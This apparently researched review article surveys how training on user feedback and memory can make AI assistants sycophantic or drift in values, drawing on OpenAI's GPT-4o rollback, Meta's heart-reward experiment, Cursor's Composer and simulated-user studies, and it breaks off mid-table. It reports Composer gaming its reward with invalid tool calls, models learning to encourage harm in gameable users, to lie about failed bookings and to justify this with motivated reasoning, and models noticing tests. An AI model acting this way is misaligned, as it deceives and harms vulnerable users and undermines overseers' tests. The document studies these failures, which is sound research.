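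OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. An optional "alpha" phase would let interested users try some models early. The company planned to keep learning from feedback but weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

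The blocking rule addresses the mistake, because testers' doubts could now stop a release. The alpha phase and the focus on long-term satisfaction are less reassuring. People who volunteer to try a model early are probably more enthusiastic about it than most users. Focusing on long-term satisfaction helps only if people eventually tire of flattery, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to a model that had agreed with them.

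OpenAI followed up on some of this in an addendum to the safety report for GPT-5, which introduced test sets for mental health and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings mattered. The effect of heart reactions in Meta AI is clearer, because Han and colleagues at Meta trained three variants of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much a heart counted in training.

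Each variant learned from a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgments. A third reward, which predicted whether a reply would get a heart, was weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then assigned users to the variants at random, and each variant answered at least a million prompts.

| Variant | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
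|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | None | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means going from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to 1,280. The moderate variant's gain is much less certain than the aggressive variant's. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to nearly 19%, and even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have sent many of them.

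Training on hearts mainly changed the model's tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Among the most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The aggressive variant also began to end conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the model said goodbye after each message. Both variants trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

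Han and colleagues report no visible gaming of the reward by the moderate variant. But in one of their examples, a user says hello and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The habit was evidently weaker at the lower weight but still present.

They also write in their introduction that the increase of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which doesn't fit their own figures very well. The aggressive variant's helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its replies were clearly less helpful by this measure, though it is hard to say by how much because scores like this have no natural zero. The researchers also found that the heart reward sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to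 counteract the penalties.

The heart reward was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the researchers thought it useful only for tone and style. They did not measure whether the warmer variants agreed with users' mistakes more often. The experiment therefore shows that a model will learn the style that earns approval, but not whether its views would also change to win approval.

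The team noticed the goodbyes by reading the replies, then counted them. They suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, but they did not try this, and they advise keeping the weight on hearts low. Their reward model could predict which version of the assistant would get more hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions. They propose using it with other checks to decide which versions to release. Used alone, it would have ranked the aggressive variant first.

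### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned from its users much faster. As Jackson and colleagues described the system in March 2026, software on the user's side recorded how people responded to Composer's work. Cursor collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people using the current version, turned their responses into rewards and adjusted all of the model's weights. Cursor released the new version if it showed no significant decline on a set of tests.

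Cursor used the five-hour cycle so that each version would learn entirely, or almost entirely, from reactions to its own work. Training on reactions to an older version makes a habit more likely to grow past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error for these gains, so it is hard to know how reliable they are.

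Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. It works by calling tools that read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. An invalid call on a hard task therefore avoided the penalty for a failed attempt, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Cursor doesn't explain in its account how anyone noticed the problem.

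The other habit was asking needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it lost no reward for code it did not write, and it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, however many questions Composer had already asked. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward to stop the fall.

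Both of Composer's habits exploited gaps in what Cursor measured, and neither flattered users. A developer that has found such a gap can fix it more easily than it can correct for users who reward the wrong thing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this sort of cheating easier to catch, because people with work to do will complain, whereas a simulation just gives the cheating model a higher score. This is a fair point about code, since a programmer soon finds out whether a program runs, but it applies less well to advice. The people in OpenAI's A/B test were real users too, and they liked the flattering version. Even Cursor, by its own account, discovered the needless questions from a chart of editing rates rather than from widespread complaints.

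Cursor was also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations by training it on how each one used it. This would keep one organisation's habits from spreading to everyone else, but it would also remove feedback from outsiders that might have corrected those habits.

### How the three cases compare

| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Meta AI | Cursor's Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, added to other rewards | Hearts, added to other rewards | Users' responses to its work, including its edits |
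| Speed | One update, released over two days | One training run of one to two days for each variant | A new version as often as every five hours |
| What went wrong | Flattery and validation of harmful feelings | Needless goodbyes and lower helpfulness scores | Broken tool calls and needless questions |
| Who noticed | Some expert testers beforehand, then staff watching live use and feedback | Researchers reading replies | Staff monitoring editing rates; not stated for tool calls |
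| Time to notice | About two days after full release | Not stated | Not stated |

All three cases show fast shifts in style and conduct that affected everyone who used the new version, rather than a slow drift toward one group of users. None of the companies reported who supplied the reactions or whether most came from a few enthusiasts. The GPT-4o problem came from a single update, so it had no time to build up. Composer went through many updates in a row, but they changed how it worked, not what it treated as true or good.

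Meta's experiment comes closest to the supplement example, because users gave hearts disproportionately often in emotional conversations, and the manner this produced also appeared in other conversations. But people who like a warm chatbot aren't a community with a shared belief, and Meta compared kinds of conversation, not groups of users.

The GPT-4o problem was also easy to spot, because flattery can appear in a conversation about anything and hundreds of millions of people could notice it. A change confined to answers about migraine would reach far fewer people, and many of them would be pleased with it. Experiments with simulated users can test this kind of change more directly, because the researchers decide who gives the feedback.

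### What labs said about user feedback in 2026, and how sycophantic their models are

The companies behind the biggest general-purpose assistants have said much less than Cursor about how much users' reactions influence training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes training on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also says that paid workers help improve the models through tasks such as choosing between replies. It does not mention users' thumbs ratings, although the private datasets could include them and Anthropic's privacy terms allow their use. OpenAI's statements from 2025 are more specific than Anthropic's.

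OpenAI's own tests show large falls in sycophancy. PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian technology article, reports that sycophantic replies in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a benchmark results page, lists scores of 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In OpenAI's early measurements of live use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. But OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these figures are better evidence of how the company responded to the GPT-4o episode than of how ChatGPT behaves today.

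*R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check, confirms Anthropic's report that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that penalises agreement can evidently go too far, which leaves users with good ideas worse off.

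Less sycophancy toward users doesn't guarantee honesty in general. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompt instructions to assert something false, if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless. System prompts are usually written by businesses that build products on the model, so this is deference to those businesses rather than to users.

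On another test, GPT-4o does better than GPT-5.2, the reverse of what OpenAI's own test suggested for GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists sycophancy rates from April 2026 of 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 53% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and 34% for GPT-4o. If each rate comes from 100 cases, as the title implies, it could be off by about ten points either way, which is not enough to explain the difference. The tests probably measure different things, and several versions of the model have been called "GPT-4o". Wizwand is an aggregator, so its table is a weak source, but the contradiction is a good reason not to compare scores from different tests.

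TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, but gave in after users pushed them for several rounds. A test that asks each question only once would miss this. One of the universities says that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

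Newer models also often detect that they are being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had described the effects in Sonnet 5 as modest. If a model flatters people less when it detects a test, audits will understate how much it flatters them in ordinary conversations. Measurements of live use, like the ones OpenAI made for GPT-5, largely avoid that problem.

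## Can an assistant drift with some users and stay the same with others?

GPT-4o's flattery reached everyone who used the update, but training on feedback can also change what an assistant tells one kind of user while other people go on getting sound answers. In the supplement example, the assistant could change in three ways:

- It endorses the supplement to all thousand users, as in the earlier calculations.
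- It still has one set of weights, but it endorses the supplement only to people who show some sign of believing in it, and corrects everyone else.
- Its weights stay frozen and each user has a separate memory. Each believer gradually gets what amounts to a private copy that agrees with them, and nobody else's assistant changes.

### Training on simulated users

The best evidence that an assistant can learn to treat groups of users differently comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They studied what happens when a developer keeps training a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, some of whom are gameable, meaning that harmful or deceptive replies can lead them to give positive feedback. Language models played the users because experimenting on real people would have been expensive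 and ethically doubtful.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had 128,000 opening messages across four settings and 28 narrower topics. In each round, the model answered a batch of these messages, and the simulated users rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both groups, then repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

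| Setting | Opening messages | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | The user describes a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | 12,800 | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Say the booking went through, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
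| Advice on actions | 25,600 | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, which made the user more likely to try it |
| Political questions | 12,800 | The question hints at the user's politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, every simulated user was gameable. The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid getting caught.

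### When only 2% of users are gameable

Most people who ask for help with a gambling problem would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users, most of whom rated good advice highly. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those an assistant might keep in memory. The notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while those on the others described people who made their own decisions.

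Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. In two matched conversations with a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take a little to get through his shifts. The model urges him to take it when his notes describe him as relying heavily on the chatbot's guidance, but when they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praises him for three days without the drug and questions whether he needs it.

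The trait a model uses to identify gameable users can be arbitrary. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in saying that the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described people as gullible, possibly because that description had made it more careful.

In another version, neither the notes nor the opening message distinguished the two kinds of user, so the model could only tell them apart during the conversation. It encouraged harm in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. An assistant that targets one group can therefore also harm people who never rewarded it for doing so.

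### Why a small group is enough

A group's weight in the feedback matters much less once the model can recognise the group's members. In the formula for the trained policy, the reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x, which includes any notes about the user. The same question is therefore a different prompt when it comes from a recognisable believer, and only believers rate the answers to that prompt.

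Suppose that believers prefer the answer endorsing the supplement in 95% of comparisons and other users prefer it in 5%. The endorsement then earns 2.9 units more reward than the alternative with believers and 2.9 units less with everyone else. Beta multiplies the reward in this formula, so with beta at 0.5, one update multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(0.5 × 2.9), or about 4.4, for believers and divides them by 4.4 for the others. The endorsement rate rises from 30% to 65% for believers and falls from 30% to 9% for everyone else. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. They would be the same whether believers were half of all users or one in a thousand, as long as the developer had enough ratings from each group to learn its preferences.

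Average endorsement across the thousand users falls from 30% to 12%. A developer who watched only the average would conclude that the assistant had become more accurate. Getting the other 950 users to rate more replies would help if the assistant gave everyone the same answer. Here, those extra ratings would mostly affect answers to people who don't believe in the supplement, so they would do little for the believers.

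### The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried

One remedy the researchers tried was to continue the model's safety training alongside the user feedback, by mixing in examples from public collections of human judgments about which replies are helpful and harmless. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

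The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried guiding it with a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception, but it still failed to remove much of this steering.

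The filter worked better in therapy conversations and on political questions, where it removed most of the clearly harmful ones. But the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that remained. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't prevent this, because many acceptable examples that lean the same way can teach a model to go further than any of them.

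Standard tests also missed much of the change. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. This makes sense if the model behaves badly only when it recognises a certain kind of person, since the test questions contain no sign of one. Adding safety data improved the models' test scores but did not make them much less harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer could easily have thought the safety data had fixed the problem.

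### Reasoning that justifies what training rewarded

Williams and colleagues also had one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost never led it to reconsider harmful advice, and usually presented the advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, it wrote that he needed methamphetamine to keep his job, and that agreeing with him would keep him coming back. With the other set of notes, it wrote that a relapse would harm him further.

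The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who build a case for what they already want to do. Their evidence is a selection of examples, and they pressed the model hard to explain its motives because milder instructions produced only vague answers. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what produced its reply, so these examples don't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

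Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, measured the effect more systematically. They trained the same small model to favour one side of a choice, such as a reward now over a larger one later, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to support the choice it had learned. This happened with harmful requests and with ordinary decisions about risk and delay, whichever side the training had favoured.

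An AI judge scored how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the judge's. Carroll worked on both studies, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. If the pattern holds more widely, an assistant asked why it endorses a supplement may give a good-sounding reason even when the real cause is that believers liked the answer.

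### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and then gave better ratings. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their results show that this kind of targeting can happen, but not how often it would happen in a real product.

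The 2% result comes only from therapy talk, where the notes were written to separate the two kinds of user. Real signs would usually be weaker. If 2% of users are gameable and a sign is ten times as common among them as among others, a person who shows it has only a 17% chance of being gameable. If the sign is a hundred times as common, the chance is 67%. A model that relied on the weaker sign would mostly encourage the wrong people and get poor ratings for it. But longer conversations make the two kinds of user easier to tell apart. When the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to distinguish, the model had difficulty after one message but none after two.

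All the models were small ones from 2024. The result isn't peculiar to Llama, since Gemma 2 models also became more harmful, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. But nobody seems to have published a direct replication with a newer, larger model. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a related finding, that models competing for simulated audiences became misaligned, but it doesn't test whether a model singles out a small group.

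Current models can treat vulnerable people differently without any such training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as customer assistants for companies with a hidden goal. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

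To isolate the effect of vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said that money was tight with otherwise identical customers who said that it was no problem. Across nine open models, the hidden goal made the models use the customer's statement as leverage more often, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight. It was 6.7 points larger for customers who said they were anxious than for those who said they were calm. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way, while GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pushed the company's goal. Instructions caused this behaviour, not feedback, but it shows that many newer models can already do what user ratings would have to reward.

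Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm come from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. Nobody has shown that this training was the cause.

### More agreement from a remembered user

An assistant with frozen weights can't learn from ratings in this way, but what it remembers about a person may still make it agree with them more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked them for advice about ten personal conflicts.

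The conflicts came from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the poster had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without any context | Change with the conversation history, in points | Change with the memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
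| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile had a much larger effect than the full history on three of the models, although it contained less information. It came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MIT EECS's February 2026 account of the research, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

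Much of this extra agreement therefore does not bring the assistant closer to the particular user's outlook. To test for that shift separately, the researchers had two of the models explain policies on ten political topics and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the conversation history made no significant difference. But the explanations matched a student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had a very accurate picture of the student's politics than when it had none.

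The sample was small and included only students, and the researchers built their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial products directly. GPT-5.1's result also shows that an assistant can use a person's history without becoming more agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, likewise found mixed effects across nine models. Personal information made the models more emotionally aligned with the user, but its effect on their independence of judgment depended on their role.

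### Beliefs that change during a conversation

A long conversation can also change the positions a model takes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to the conversation, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases.

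Reading alone had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political survey questions after reading long texts, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The answers tended to move toward the politics of the text. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the change. An assistant's memory might therefore influence its answer about the supplement even if the developer deleted every note that mentioned the supplement.

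The debate figures probably overstate how changeable these models are in general, because the researchers chose safety questions on which two models disagreed. They also measured the change immediately afterward and did not check whether it lasted. A shift that disappears when the chat is closed isn't value drift, but a shift could last if the assistant saved a summary of the conversation and used it in the next one.

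### Learning the wrong lesson from a good rating

Some agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, store a record of what they did and how people rated it, which brings back the incentive to please users without any change to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 short histories of this kind for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models along with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good ratings before, even though it was now bad for the user or the company. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. None of the models made such choices without the stored histories.

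Shao and colleagues wrote these histories to be misleading, so they also let a customer service agent build its own history over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved safely until about the sixtieth, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. The researchers tested it with only ten questions at a time, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the episode shows that drift through memory can begin with a single rating.

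Telling the models to treat their memories as reference material and decide independently reduced bad choices in the written histories from 71.8% to 51.4%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this problem, describes a medical case close to the supplement example. A user reports that caffeine relieves headaches, the agent stores this as a success, and each later use of the note makes it look more like established evidence.

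### Who gets the changed answers

A change in an assistant's behavior can reach every user who shares the memory or weights that changed. The customer service agent had frozen weights, but if a company gives all its customers one agent with one memory, a refund that pleased one customer can affect how the agent treats the next. Giving each user a separate memory prevents this, but then that user supplies all the feedback that shapes the memory, and no other user's objections can balance it.

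| | Everyone gets the change | A recognisable group gets it | One user gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the change | Shared weights or shared memory | Shared weights | That user's memory |
| Feedback that matters most | From whoever gives the most | From the group itself | From that user |
| Effect on a newcomer | Same answers as everyone else | Depends on whether they resemble the group | None |
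| Way to undo it | Restore earlier weights or clear the shared memory | Restore earlier weights or retrain | Delete the notes |

In practice, a shared assistant that recognises believers differs from a set of private copies mainly in how it treats newcomers. Someone who has just heard about the supplement and asks about it hopefully might sound like a believer. The shared assistant could then endorse the supplement in their first conversation, even though they had never rated anything. Deleting their notes might not help if the assistant was responding to their wording. A private copy would give the same person the original answer at first and change only as their own history built up.

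Private copies can also lead to a shared assistant that treats groups differently. If the company trains the next version on believers' rated conversations with their notes included, the model can learn to associate such notes with approval. Williams and colleagues warn that users could unintentionally train a model this way to respond harmfully to their own profile.

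## When does a habit of pleasing become a change of values?

An assistant that praises the migraine supplement to a believer may have changed in one of three ways. It may have learned only what that person likes to hear, begun to favour the believers' aims in everything it does for them, or begun to treat the supplement as effective no matter who is asking. All three changes can produce the same reply in a chat with a believer.

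### How to tell the three changes apart

An assistant can tell a user what they want to hear only if it can guess what that is. An assistant that favours the user's aims will slant its work toward them even when the user never sees the result. One that holds the user's view gives the same answer when that user is absent and nobody has hinted at an opinion.

Flattering users and adopting their views are both value drift if the behavior lasts and the developer would not endorse it, since even plain flattery puts approval above accuracy. But flattery mainly misleads users who show what they hope to hear, while a view the assistant holds affects what it tells everyone.

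| Test | Says what the user wants to hear | Favours the user's aims | Holds the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believer asks whether the supplement works | Endorses it | Endorses it | Endorses it |
| A believer has the assistant sort 200 patient reports and send the totals straight to a journal | Sorts fairly | Counts doubtful reports as successes | Counts doubtful reports as successes |
| An unknown user asks how to prevent migraine | Gives the original answer | Gives the original answer | Recommends the supplement |
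| A user who distrusts supplements asks whether this one works | Says no | Says no | Endorses it |
| An unknown user asks about a knee brace with glowing reviews and failed trials | Trusts the trials | Trusts the trials | Trusts the reviews, if the change goes beyond the supplement |

The assistant has nobody to flatter in the sorting task, because the believer never sees the totals. The distrustful user is included because an assistant trained mostly on believers' chats might assume that any stranger who mentions migraine is also a believer, and try to please them as one. The knee brace case distinguishes a false belief about one product from a change in how the assistant weighs evidence, which is closer to what people usually mean by a value.

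These tests also need a control, because almost any fine-tuning makes a model less consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how consistently models repeated an answer while playing the same character. Training on insecure code cut that consistency by 75% on average, and training on secure code still cut it by 60%. A fair test would therefore repeat each question many times and compare the assistant with a copy trained on the same amount of feedback from people with no view about the supplement.

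### How far a habit of pleasing spreads

Sycophancy spreads easily from one subject to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on excessively sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then tested them on other subjects such as finance, security and sport. The models were about as sycophantic on these as on the subject they were trained on. When the team did the same with unsafe advice, it spread less readily. Updating only a model's last few layers, the final stages of its processing, limited the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy.

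These models learned from written examples, not ratings, and they were still answering someone they could flatter. The result shows that their habit of pleasing extended to more subjects, but not what they would do if there were nobody to please.

Whether a habit spreads also depends on the instruction under which the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught four habits, including sycophancy, to 120 versions of two small models. Each version was trained under one of 15 opening instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a request to play a character. A habit tended to stay with its instruction if that instruction had put the model in an internal state far from its default one, and to spread if the two states were close. The correlation between this distance and how closely the habit stayed with its instruction was 0.72 for one model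 and 0.59 for the other.

The researchers trained the model to be sycophantic using only examples in which the user was right. The model learned to praise a correct solution before solving the problem, and the researchers then tested how often it confirmed wrong solutions. When the model learned this while instructed to act as a playful character, the habit was 26 points stronger under that instruction than under others. The gap fell to 5.6 points when the researchers had first trained the playful character to answer like the default assistant. Ordinary users mostly talk to the default assistant, so habits learned from their feedback should be among those that spread most.

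OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this in the company's own models, which started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That reward had favoured replies with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds of the goblin mentions. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction as with it.

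Replies that mentioned goblins then turned up among the training examples for GPT-5.5. That model had the same habit, although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. This is good evidence that a habit can outlast the setting that rewarded it and pass to a later model, though a verbal tic is not a value and the reward came from OpenAI rather than users.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on other tasks.

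Others have since reproduced it with different training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a large Llama model gave no misaligned answers before it was trained on risky financial advice and 40.7% afterward. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to give bad medical advice, and its scores on two general tests of alignment, scored from 0 to 1, dropped by 0.36 and 0.46.

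Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that after harmful training, a model gives much worse answers to some questions than to others, and that its internal activity before the training partly predicts which ones.

None of these experiments trained a model to flatter, so they don't show that flattery has the same effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic became more sensitive to signs that someone was testing them. It also points out that sycophancy, unlike scheming, does not require a model to have any lasting goal.

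### Persona vectors and the direction for sycophancy

Researchers can also look for a change of character inside the model. While a model processes text, its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, its activations. In 2025 a team at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions among those numbers that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method can find such a direction automatically from a plain description of the trait. Researchers can then add it to the model's state:

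new activation = old activation + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The same direction can show whether training is making a model more sycophantic and which examples are likely to do so.

Later work suggests that models already have a disposition to sycophancy, which training strengthens or weakens. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the directions for several traits formed early in pre-training and still worked in the finished assistant. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested directions for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not designed to counter sycophancy. The best of these reduced it 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in one model and 98% as much in another. If the disposition is already there, believers' thumbs-up would only have to strengthen it, not create it.

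*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews other studies that found the direction for sycophancy to be independent of the one for truthfulness. Agreement and flattery also have separate directions. A model could therefore become much more agreeable while still representing internally that the user is wrong. This would be pure flattery, and tests with an unknown or distrustful user should show no change in its values.

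Researchers have tried to check this with truth probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to detect whether it represents a statement as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus. Instructions and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on the probes' outputs. Training that caused emergent misalignment shifted those outputs broadly, and character training shifted them somewhat.

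*Believe It or Not* (2025) got a different result for planted facts. After fine-tuning on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, probes classified the claim as true and the real fact as false. Just putting the claim in the prompt often caused the same errors. The two studies used different material and methods, so we can't yet tell from a probe alone whether an assistant believes in the supplement.

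### Models trained to win an audience

The experiments described so far mostly taught the unwanted behaviour directly, but El and Zou only rewarded success with an audience. They had two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. The model wrote two versions of each item, and twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

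Models trained by the second method won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to have each problem, before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen model | Llama model |
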